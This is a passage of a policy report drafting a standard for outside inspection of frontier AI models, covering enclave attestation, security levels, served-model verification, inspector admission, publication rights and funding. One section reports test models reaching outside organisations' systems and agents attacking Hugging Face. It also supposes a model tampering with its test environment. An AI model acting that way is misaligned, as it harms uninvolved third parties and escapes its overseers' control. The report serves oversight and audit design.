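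Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe similar procedures for bringing a secret model and secret tests together:

1. The enclave starts up. Each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the program that will run the tests. These hashes are called measurements.
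2. The enclave creates a new pair of keys. The private one never leaves its protected memory.
3. The developer and the inspector each send the enclave a random number that they have not used before.
4. The chip signs a report for each of them that contains the measurements, the enclave's new public key and the random number. The random number shows that the report is fresh and not a recording of an old one.
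5. Each side checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the measurements with the values it expects. It can work out those values by building the software from its public source code, or ask someone it trusts to do so.
6. If everything matches, the developer sends the encrypted parameters, together with their decryption key. It locks that key with the enclave's public key, so only this enclave can open it. The inspector sends her tests in the same way.
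7. The enclave runs the tests, releases the agreed result and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

The fifth step is the hard one, because a measurement is useful only to someone who knows what software it represents, and developers keep their serving software secret. The inspector can then confirm only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE" (Imamura 2026, *Attestable Audit*). She cannot rule out that the software is copying her tests to a disk.

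To get around this, Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out any code it considers secret, as long as that code calls only functions from a public list. The list contains basic mathematical operations and nothing that can open a network connection. The enclave checks that the hidden code follows this rule, so the inspector knows it can't send her tests anywhere, even though she can't see what it calculates.

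They tried the wider system on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in a pilot they published in November 2026. The model ran in an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested it with prompts that no model had processed before, about subjects such as chemical weapons and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of prompts. The pilot was a large step forward from a 2024 trial between Anthropic and the British testing body, which used GPT-2 and five rows of data. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still described the technique as proven only on a small model.

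The pilot was less independent than the phrase "double-blind" suggests. AVERI accepted that it could not check all the code, because Gemini relies on proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace. Outsiders also could not reproduce the exact builds of the operating system. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chipmaker do not collude. Here the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model being tested and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google, though with fewer things than over an ordinary connection.

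The pilot also tested only outputs, which AVERI's staff decrypted and graded. The design does not rule out experiments on activations, but nobody has yet shown them in an enclave on a closed frontier model. Trask and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review, not computing power. A standard could help most here by setting one agreement and one set of approved software for everybody.

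### What the chips protect and what that costs

Confidential computing means running programs in such hardware. On recent Nvidia systems, the protected area includes the main processor's memory, the GPUs and the connections between them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs run with the protection on and off, on a single machine with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs.

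| Job | Speed lost to the protection |
|---|---|
| Model with 229 billion parameters on four chips, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Model with 8 billion parameters on one chip, standard software | 34 to 39% |
| Model with 9 billion parameters on one chip, instructions sent singly | About 48% |
| Training on eight chips | 10 to 13% |

Protection hardly slows the calculations, but it does slow communication, because the system encrypts every instruction to a GPU and everything the GPUs send to one another. Sending one instruction took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Tuned software rarely incurs this delay because it records a long series of instructions and sends them as a single package. In a simulated model with about 181 instructions per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long when the software sent instructions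 one at a time, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them as a package.

That is awkward for interpretability research, because an experiment that interrupts the model to read and change activations tends to break up the package. An inspector should probably expect speeds nearer the bottom of the range for inference. At half speed, the 200 chip-hours a week in the sample permission profile would do the work of about 100. The hardware also disables detailed profiling and fine-grained timers, since these could leak information about protected memory. Few inspectors need these tools, but they help in finding out why an experiment is slow.

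Model size is less of an obstacle than it was. In early 2025 Tlaie and Farrell wrote that nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters, and Asad and Grunseid have since run one with 397 billion parameters in an enclave. Eight B200 chips have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. At two bytes, the model would need several machines, which the benchmark did not cover. Large models also leave less spare capacity for busy periods. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that the larger of its two models could saturate at fewer simultaneous requests when protection was on.

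Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured speed and assumed the hardware was secure. Researchers have published physical attacks on this kind of hardware. According to SecurityWeek, one of these attacks also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, and Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to resist attacks that require physical access. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can forge attestation reports, so the seven steps above would appear to succeed on an unprotected machine.

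Imamura concludes that the machine should belong to a third party with no reason to cheat either side, and suggests cloud companies because they guard their data centres closely. That works for a small software firm but is harder for frontier AI, where a cloud company such as Google may also be the developer. The standard should at least require that neither the developer nor the inspector can get to the machine unsupervised, since an enclave in the developer's own building is weak evidence that the developer isn't cheating.

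### Which attackers a host could withstand

A standard needs a more precise term than "secure". RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, each corresponding to a class of attacker. A system at SL3, for example, should probably keep out attackers of the third class. The examples below come from Tlaie and Farrell, who applied RAND's classes of attacker to remote evaluations. The last column is an estimate, not a RAND rating.

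| Level | Attacker | Example during an inspection | Host that might reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | Someone finds an access key that an inspector posted by accident | Any competent host |
| SL2 | Professional, opportunistic hackers | A phishing message tricks an inspector into giving up her login | A well-run commercial service |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | An inspector's carelessly stored credentials get into the wrong hands | Isolated machines on which no employee can act alone |
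| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading cyber powers | Intruders exploit a known flaw that the host has not repaired | A guarded site with enclaves and very few connections |
| SL5 | The best-resourced state campaigns | Spies use unknown flaws to steal the parameters | Probably none today |

The enclave appears only at SL4, and only together with guards, because the published attacks show that it isn't enough on its own. It also doesn't make up for a host's carelessness elsewhere. If staff keep an unencrypted backup of the parameters on an ordinary server, thieves will target the backup instead.

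Someone who steals an inspector's login is still bound by her permissions, including her limit of 10 megabytes a day, while someone who captures the host gets everything. A standard can therefore require only SL2 for the inspector's own computer but SL4 for the machines that hold the parameters. Without this distinction, a small university group would have to meet requirements meant for a data centre.

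A sensible minimum for the host is the security level at which the developer already keeps the same model. This prevents an inspection from giving attackers an easier route to the model, and it stops a developer from demanding SL5 of an inspection host when its own service is at SL3. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) applies the same principle to monitoring equipment, which should not make the building where it is installed less secure. A voluntary standard is unlikely to go much further. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND report, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) expect that only rules backed by law would set requirements high enough to defend against states.

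### Keeping the inspector's tests from the developer

The inspector also needs to keep her questions secret, because if they enter the next model's training data, that model may answer them well without being any safer. This can happen unintentionally, since developers store conversations and later train on some of them. According to Trask and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of the 31 models they examined. If a developer promises to keep no logs, the inspector has no way to check.

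An enclave gives the researcher stronger assurance than a promise from the developer. Intervention graphs suit enclaves well because they use only operations from a set list, which Trask and colleagues require of hidden code. The automatic checker can run inside the enclave, so the developer never sees the researcher's experiment.

This secrecy also protects a dishonest inspector. If she uses a version without refusal training to plan a real attack, the developer won't notice, because it can't read her prompts. The two sides could install an automatic misuse detector in the enclave, but a test of dangerous capabilities consists of the same requests that the detector looks for. The egress limit still works, because the host can count bytes it can't read. Beyond that, the developer has to rely on whoever vetted the inspector.

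She will also have to give up some secrecy at the end. A developer can't repair a fault from a score alone, so it will ask for examples, and each example she hands over is useless for the next test. She can prepare by writing two sets of prompts of similar difficulty, one to disclose with her findings and one to keep secret.

### Whether the public gets the same model

An inspection is of little use to customers if they are using a different model from the one inspected. The developer may have trained the model further since the inspection or compressed it to save money. It might also have shown the inspector a better-behaved version on purpose.

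#### A published fingerprint

The simplest safeguard is for the developer to publish a hash of the inspected parameters. Hashing 2 terabytes at a gigabyte per second takes about half an hour, and the hash reveals nothing usable about the parameters. The hash should also cover the tokeniser, the system prompt, the filters and the settings, since each can change the model's answers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a precedent from Microsoft, an Azure service with a public policy that names the approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt.

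A fingerprint commits the developer to one model, so the developer can't later claim that the inspector tested another. It does not show which model the production machines have loaded, and even a harmless change in number format produces a new fingerprint. Schnabl and colleagues deal with the second problem by compressing the model inside an enclave, which then signs a statement that the new fingerprint belongs to a compressed version of the original model. The statement does not prove that the compressed model behaves the same as the original, so an inspector should test the version that customers get. In their tests, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9 per cent for the 16-bit version, although part of the gap may be because the two versions could take in different amounts of text.

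#### Attested runs

Schnabl and colleagues also designed a way to show customers that the model answering them is the one that was audited. One enclave runs the audit and signs the result together with the hashes of the model and the tests. A public log stores the signed statement. When a customer later sends a prompt, a second enclave checks that its model has the same hash and returns the answer with a signed link to the audit result.

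Their prototype used Amazon enclaves that had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The slowdown and higher cost reflect the lack of a GPU more than the overhead of attestation. The newer measurements on B200 chips suggest that a developer with tuned software could serve customers from enclaves and lose only a few per cent in speed.

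Imamura sketches a similar scheme in which an enclave certifies a model's test scores, and an open-source server later proves that it has loaded the same parameters. His prototype tested only the certification step, and used Python code rather than a language model. He notes that a developer can run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, a loophole that affects both designs. The standard therefore has to prescribe the tests and their settings, and an independent party should keep a list of every audit.

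Attestation also covers only answers that come with a signature. A developer could serve most customers from attested machines and a few from others, and most people would never check for the signature. Their software would have to check automatically and warn them when it was missing, as a browser does with an insecure website.

#### Re-running a sample

A developer that does not use enclaves can record what its service produces and let someone re-run part of it. In Cankaya's design, simple devices on the network cables hash all the traffic that enters and leaves the machines. The hashes go to the verifier, and the conversations stay with the developer. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer must supply the matching conversations to an isolated set of machines in its own building. Those machines check the conversations against the hashes, repeat the calculation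 and release little more than a verdict.

Sampling works because the developer doesn't know in advance which answers the verifier will choose. If a fraction *p* of the answers came from another model and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1 per cent, 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance, however many answers the service produced. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the same chance takes about 3,000 checks. A substitution that affects one customer in a million would almost certainly go undetected.

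Answers from the correct model can also fail the check, since two runs of the same model need not match digit for digit. If one such answer in 1,000 fails, 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm. *DiFR* (2025) addresses verification under these conditions, and Cankaya points to a system called Verde that gets identical results from different Nvidia chips by fixing the order of additions. Whatever method it adopts, a standard has to specify what happens when a difference exceeds the permitted margin, because otherwise a developer could dismiss a real substitution as a rounding error.

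Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designed the system for treaties between rival states that trust no common chipmaker. Each side brings its own computers, and the system releases a result only if the computers agree. The design is a working draft and much more elaborate than an agreement between an auditor and a company requires. An auditor could begin by sending her own prompts through ordinary customer accounts and having the host rerun them on the inspected model. This involves no customer's conversations, but a developer that recognised her accounts could send her prompts to the inspected model and everyone else's to another.

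She might not need the second run if she could identify the model from its answers alone. Brundage and colleagues say techniques for doing this may detect significant changes to the model's parameters, but their limits need more study. They could serve as an inexpensive first check, followed by a proper re-run if they detect a change.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here, it would show that parameters matching the published fingerprint produce a given answer from a given prompt. The proof would not require an enclave or trust in a chipmaker.

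Cryptographic proofs of inference are slow to make. In March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reported new measurements of a system called zkLLM on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Making one proof took 388 seconds, and checking it took 2.4 seconds. The proof was 183 kilobytes long. *DiFR* cites older figures of 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. If every token needed a separate proof, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days to prepare and 18 days to prove. A model can also score a finished text in one pass, so proving that pass might take far less time, but even a few minutes per answer rules out checking a service with millions of users.

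*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so many machines can share the work. Each layer's proof takes about 7 kilobytes, but the paper reports that size only for models up to 768 activations wide, while the example in the previous section had 16,384.

The March paper also proposes a much faster method, which took milliseconds. It is fast because it reveals only the values along a path through the model for the verifier to check. Those values include parameters, so the method may suit a service that runs an open model, where nobody needs to hide them. For a closed model, each proof would have to count towards the egress limit. A proof is about 3.4 megabytes, so 60 of them would exceed the whole 200-megabyte budget for an inspection.

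According to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), an ordinary proof of inference shows only that some set of private parameters produces the answer. To show anything about the inspected model, a proof has to refer to the fingerprint of that model's parameters.

For now, a standard could require the fingerprint from every developer and re-runs of the auditor's own prompts. Attested serving is a realistic next requirement because it adds little overhead on current chips. Zero-knowledge proofs could at best settle a dispute about a single answer from a small model.

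### Protecting people outside the test

The machines have to protect the developer and the inspector from each other, but a test can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. To find out whether a model can break into a network, an inspector gives it hacking tools and a practice target. In 2026, models reached the systems of real organisations from tests that operators had misconfigured. Those organisations had not agreed to take part, and no contract between a developer and an inspector protects them.

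An enclave keeps outsiders from looking in, so it does not solve the problem of a model that gets out. It may make the problem worse, because the people who would normally notice strange behaviour can't see what the model is doing. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its own test environment, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop. But a model can attack another company's server without changing anything in its own environment. And if the approved configuration contains an open connection by mistake, attestation will still confirm that the machine matches that configuration.

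The protection has to come from the network around the machine. For a test of hacking ability, the practice targets should run on the same isolated network as the model, with no route to the internet. If the test needs outside software, the host can copy it in beforehand. Before the host loads the model, someone who did not build the environment should try to connect out of it, using the same tools and permissions the model will have. A written statement that the test is offline is not enough, because a person who misconfigured the environment by mistake would sign it in good faith.

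During the test, equipment outside the enclave should block and record every attempt to connect to an unapproved address, which it can do without reading the inspector's prompts. Any such attempt should stop the run automatically. The same equipment can enforce the egress limit, but the two rules need separate settings, because leaking a few kilobytes of parameters is harmless, while sending a few kilobytes may be enough to attack an outside server. In the Gemini pilot's design, the only special power given to whoever launches the enclave is to switch it off. For a dangerous test, the host should also be able to switch it off, and should have a person on duty who can do so and who knows how to contact any organisation whose systems the model may have reached.

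## Admitting inspectors and fixing their rights and duties

Even when a host's machines are secure, someone has to decide which inspectors get a login, what they may publish and when their access ends. At present the developer usually makes these decisions.

Vetting achieves little if the people who pass it receive copies of the model. In February 2023, Meta gave a new model called LLaMA to outside researchers it had approved. Hurel and colleagues recount that the whole model, including its parameters, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The simpler explanation for the leak is that Meta handed out copies, though they blame human and technical errors and inadequate protection. If 1,000 approved people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a copy, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent, and nobody can take back a leaked file.

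Under the minimum clause, the parameters stay on the host's machines, so vetting only has to keep out people who would abuse a session and give readers some reason to trust the findings of the inspectors it admits.

### From application to departure

The table below proposes a procedure. The "panel" is a small group appointed by whoever coordinates the standard, and none of its members works for a developer or an applicant. The drafters would set the figures in square brackets.

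| Step | What happens | Who decides | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The inspector states her question, the functions she needs and who will take part | Panel, within [10] working days | Written reasons, then a second panel with different members |
| Conflict check | She declares funders, shares, contracts and job offers | Panel | She removes the conflict and reapplies, or appeals to the second panel |
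| Security review | She shows how she protects logins and stored data | Independent security assessor | A list of faults to repair, then a new review |
| Credentials | She gets a personal login with a fixed permission profile and end date | Host | Panel rules within [2] working days |
| Sessions | She runs experiments and the host logs them | Host, which may suspend her | Panel rules within [2] working days, and she gets the lost days back |
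| Reporting | She tells the developer about faults, and about urgent dangers within [24] hours | Inspector | The developer may ask the panel for more time to repair a fault |
| Publication | She sends the developer a draft | Inspector, subject to redactions | A referee rules on disputed redactions |
| Departure | Her login expires and she deletes her data | Host | Panel may extend her access |

The panel should judge whether an applicant can do the work competently and securely. Being on a state register of auditors could count as evidence, but a university group that isn't on one should still be eligible. The developer should be able to object to an applicant, for example because the applicant works for a rival, but only on grounds from a published list.

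Conflicts of interest are harder to judge. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it. The AI Evaluator Forum also rules out other significant commercial business with frontier developers and any payment that depends on the findings. This difference matters for Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. The forum's wording would therefore exclude Accenture.

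Developers worry about a different conflict, that an inspector will carry their secrets to a rival. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That seems reasonable for individuals, but applying it to organisations would exclude METR, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have since engaged, and the field has too few experienced evaluators to give each developer its own.

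The security review has to allow for attacks on good evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 thieves stole one of its access keys for public models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, and it increased its spending on security. A reviewer should count such a disclosure in the applicant's favour, or evaluators will learn not to report attacks. A small group could pass the review more easily if the host lent it a locked-down laptop.

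An inspector's login should give access only to what the inspection needs. Hurel and colleagues describe how thieves in 2025 stole tokens from Salesloft's Drift, a chatbot that customers had connected to their Salesforce accounts. The thieves used the tokens to take large volumes of customer data, which they searched for more passwords and keys. A thief could do much less with an inspector's login that works only for one model and one month.

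According to Reuters, the laboratories would like their own employees to watch embedded teams during sessions. An observer could stop an inspector from photographing a screen. The observer should come from the host's security staff, and neither the observer nor whoever reviews the inspector's requests should report to the team that built the model.

Deleting the data when an inspection ends protects the developer, but the inspector may need the transcripts to defend her findings if the developer disputes them six months later. A neutral party could keep a sealed copy for the [24] months that the permission profile sets for the host's records, and open it only if one side challenges the report. Everything else should be deleted. Hurel and colleagues mention a contractor of Anthropic's that left a folder of fine-tuning instructions open to anyone, and such data is easy to overlook when a project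 ends.

### Who is responsible for each control

Hurel and colleagues' Google-supported report for RUSI lists controls against seven of the eight security problems it identifies. It assigns developers sole responsibility for every technical control, such as automatic expiry of logins. The procedural and contractual controls are as follows.

| Problem | Procedural controls | Contractual controls |
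|---|---|---|
| Theft | Access limited to the evaluation, logged and reviewed sessions, rules for storing transcripts, staff screening | Protection of intellectual property, destruction of data |
| Rebuilding | Need-to-know approval, review of query patterns | Non-compete clauses, ban on "distillation-style" logging |
| Jailbreak | Coordinated disclosure, time-limited testing | Responsible-disclosure agreements |
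| Misuse | Vetting, coordinated disclosure of dangerous capabilities | Notice to the developer within a set number of hours, safe harbour for good-faith research |
| Accidental leak | Security training, plans for unexpected discoveries, a security standard | Notice of incidents, joint security standards |
| Stolen login | Security training, monitoring for anomalies, a security standard | Notice of breaches, joint security standards, security assessment before access |
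| Lingering access | Regular checks of who has access, checklists for departure | Expiry clauses, termination procedures, a search for dormant accounts |

Developers and evaluators share responsibility for all of these except the procedural controls against rebuilding, which fall to developers alone. Sharing seems wrong for the storage of transcripts, because only the evaluator can secure them once they are on her computer. "Joint" responsibility also makes it easy for each side to assume that the other has closed an old account. A standard should name one party for each task and let the other check that it was done.

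The same report leaves out tampering, although it rates the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest form of access. It does recommend fine-tuning in a sandbox, but as a control against jailbreaks. The obvious procedural control against tampering would be for the host to confirm, when the inspector leaves, that it has deleted every altered copy and that the released model still matches its fingerprint.

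### Who controls what gets published

Publication has caused the sharpest dispute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

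Companies have a legitimate interest in withholding some facts that bear on a model's risk, such as how much the developer uses AI to build its next model, because those facts may also help a competitor learn what works. But the company decides which facts to withhold, and a redaction that protects a trade secret can also hide embarrassing information.

In May 2026, METR (2026) published its view that a section of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, which shows that an evaluator can publish criticism under a voluntary arrangement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four developers, stated that its text noted every omission important to its conclusions. METR later received deeper access but produced a less open report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions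 about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and the report lists the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. If METR had lacked that right, readers would have assumed that the remaining evidence was all there was.

Developers can also influence a report without a veto. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigate how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. The visit grew from two planned days to six, and the investigators received the fuller set of transcripts only on their third and last trip, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also told readers that their drafting and redacting decisions had been shaped by a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after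 future incidents, Reuters reports. A publication clause cannot remove that worry while access remains at the developer's discretion. This is probably the best argument for a standard that makes access an entitlement.

A clause on publication could read:

> **Publication.** (1) The inspector decides her methods, her conclusions and what she publishes. (2) She shall send the developer a draft [20] working days before publication, and the developer may request redactions only to protect trade secrets, security, personal or customer data, or public safety. (3) If she disputes a redaction, a referee independent of both sides shall read the passage in confidence and rule within [10] working days. (4) She may always state what kind of material the developer removed and whether her conclusions depend on it. (5) If others could exploit a fault, she shall withhold its details until the developer has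 repaired it, but for no more than [90] days. (6) The developer shall not withdraw access, sue, or punish an employee because of a finding or an honest answer to the inspector's questions.

The referee would improve on METR's terms at Anthropic, which allow METR to question a redaction publicly without revealing the redacted text. When the two disagree, readers have to decide which one to believe without seeing the text.

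### What embedded evaluators have received

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model comes too late for dangers that arise while the company is still training it or using it internally. In September, Amodei promised access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe some of the terms that followed.

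| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and practices | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls |
| Access | Six people with company hardware, offices and roughly the systems that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Limited information | Six people for four months, with agreed models, data and employees |
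| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Not published | Material withheld as infeasible to share, insecure or proprietary |
| Publication | No veto, narrow redactions that METR may question publicly | Needs Anthropic's approval | Two reports, with redaction of confidential evidence |

Anthropic puts evaluators into three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, and METR is in the highest. Like METR, an evaluator in the middle tier can publish without approval, but it gets less access. Restricting newcomers at first is understandable, but it means the developer alone decides when an evaluator has earned the right to criticise it freely. Under a shared standard, the panel could decide this instead, and a promotion at one company would count at the others.

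METR's access excludes the model's architecture, but an interpretability researcher under the minimum clause would learn part of it. "Employee-like" access is therefore broader than the clause in some respects and narrower in others, so neither can replace the other.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four participants are Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse model internals, which comes closest to what Bau and colleagues wanted in March 2025, an outside company studying how a closed model works. But Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds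 Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

The restrictions on talking to staff support him. Apollo may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a decent reason for that rule, since an employee may be mistaken, but it also lets OpenAI refuse to confirm something true. Apollo may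 then say that OpenAI declined. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that it expects to deepen their access, and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

Employees may hesitate to talk to inspectors even when the rules allow it. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right. A standard could at least list the subjects employees may discuss with an admitted inspector without asking first, so that they don't have to guess.

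### Researchers whom nobody invited

Most researchers work outside the AI developers and test models through ordinary accounts. If a researcher tests a model by asking it for instructions for a weapon, the developer may close her account or threaten to sue. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and others proposed a safe harbour against both. Developers would promise not to take legal action or suspend accounts over good-faith safety research that followed rules on disclosing faults. Independent reviewers would help decide whose accounts were protected, so that companies could not favour researchers they liked.

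The legal promise is easy for a developer to keep, but the promise about accounts is harder because a safety researcher and a criminal may send the same prompts, and either could claim good faith afterwards. Researchers would therefore have to register beforehand, which brings back part of the vetting that the safe harbour was meant to avoid. Light registration would be enough. Researchers would give their name, institution and research plan, and the developer would agree not to close their accounts without an independent review. Registration need not include access to model internals.

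Developers have made some progress. In February 2026, OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which verifies security researchers' identities and gives approved researchers access to more permissive models, but as Hurel and colleagues note, it covers only cybersecurity. Their own list of controls includes safe-harbour terms as contract clauses, which would protect only evaluators who already have an agreement. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* records a workshop that called for safe harbours for outside evaluators more generally. Embedding does not help a doctoral student with a standard subscription, and the AI Evaluator Forum itself says that embedding should complement broader access for independent researchers.

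### Who pays

Staff are likely to cost far more than computing. The permission profile allows 200 chip-hours a week, or about 3,400 over four months, which would cost $17,000 at an assumed $5 an hour. Six people working for the same four months amount to two person-years, which would cost $500,000 at an assumed $250,000 a year. A capability test that runs thousands of long tasks would need much more computing, but for most inspections the host could probably provide the computing for free without distorting anything.

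Deciding who should pay inspectors is difficult. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but it has also discussed pilots in which non-profits use their own money. METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its assessments. In late 2025, it said that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026 (METR, 2025). It does take free access and tokens from developers, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This makes it only modestly dependent on developers, but a company could withdraw that support after a bad report.

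Donations keep evaluators independent of the companies but can't support inspections of every frontier model. Direct payment by the companies can, but it gives evaluators a reason to keep their clients happy. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for funding that would continue after unflattering findings but doesn't say where it should come from. Developers could pay a fixed fee per model into a common fund, and the panel could choose the inspector. The cost looks manageable, since Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Either investment would average at least $200 million a year, enough to cover forty of METR's lines of work.

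### Whether businesses can use the same rules

Bau and colleagues also wanted access for start-ups that would build products on a model's internals. A company might, for instance, sell hospitals a tool that reads a model's activations and warns when the model is guessing. Such a company needs neutral access, meaning that the developer can't refuse the company or charge it more because its tool threatens the developer's own products.

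Much of the procedure would work for both businesses and auditors, who can go through the same security review, use the same interface and lose their logins in the same way. The conflict-of-interest check makes no sense for a business, because it is supposed to have a commercial interest and nobody relies on it for an impartial verdict. A business should also have no duty to publish and should pay for its computing. The non-compete clauses on the RUSI list would have to be removed for businesses, or at least narrowed to a ban on copying the model, because a company that makes tools for one developer's model will want to sell them for another's.

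The egress limit is a worse problem for businesses, because their products run every day, while an inspection ends after a month. A business that used its full 10 megabytes a day would exhaust the suggested 5-gigabyte cap for a model in 500 days, and ten such businesses would do so in 50, leaving nothing for auditors. Businesses therefore need a separate allowance and should receive only finished results, such as a one-byte warning. Even then, a million warnings a day would total a megabyte, so a popular tool would have to run inside the developer's own service.

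One set of rules can therefore cover security and the interface, but admission needs two tracks. On the auditor's track, the panel tests independence and guarantees publication. On the business track, it tests only security and hears complaints about refusals and prices. A company such as Goodfire could use both tracks, but it should not audit a developer while it sells to that developer or depends on that developer for access to a model its product uses.

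## Choosing who coordinates the standard

Somebody has to appoint the panel, referee and approved security assessors that the admission procedure needs. Hurel and colleagues sort the remaining work into three "pillars": agreeing on terms and access levels, putting secure access into practice through shared standards, and revising the rules as threats change. Their summary addresses all three to "the multistakeholder community", which includes developers, evaluators, governments and researchers, but none of them is responsible for calling the first meeting.

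### Five jobs

Coordination involves at least five jobs, which need not go to one body:

- convening: getting developers, inspectors and security specialists to the table, and deciding who votes and by when
- writing: turning what they agree into exact text, and revising it later
- hosting: running the machines on which inspections take place
- accrediting: deciding who is competent to check a host's security or an inspector's independence
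- enforcing: acting when a developer or host breaks the rules

The admission panel fits best with the accreditor, since both judge whether someone is fit for a role.

The work behind a standard can be split among several bodies, as it is for Wi-Fi. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, published the technical standard in 1997. Products from different makers often failed to work together, so in 1999 manufacturers set up what is now the Wi-Fi Alliance to test devices and license the logo. Neither body runs anyone's network, and governments enforce the rules on using radio frequencies.

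Some roles are dangerous to combine in one organization. For example, a host should not accredit the people who check its own security. Other roles can be combined with little harm if somebody independent does the testing. For encryption products, NIST writes the federal requirements, accredits commercial laboratories to test against them, and issues certificates jointly with a Canadian agency. This arrangement has worked since the 1990s, although vendors have often waited more than a year for a certificate.

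Six questions help in judging a candidate for any of these jobs:

1. Do its staff understand model internals well enough to catch a bad specification?
2. Would a developer trust it with parameters, and an inspector with her tests?
3. Could it publish something that embarrasses a large developer and survive?
4. Can it finish within about a year?
5. Does it have any legal authority?
6. Will its money last as long as the standard does?

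How much each question matters depends on the coordinator's job. A convener can manage without legal authority, but it needs independence from developers, because evaluators won't attend meetings that developers control. A host most needs the trust of both developers and evaluators. An accreditor needs lasting funds, because its approvals mean little once it has closed.

### NIST, the memo's choice

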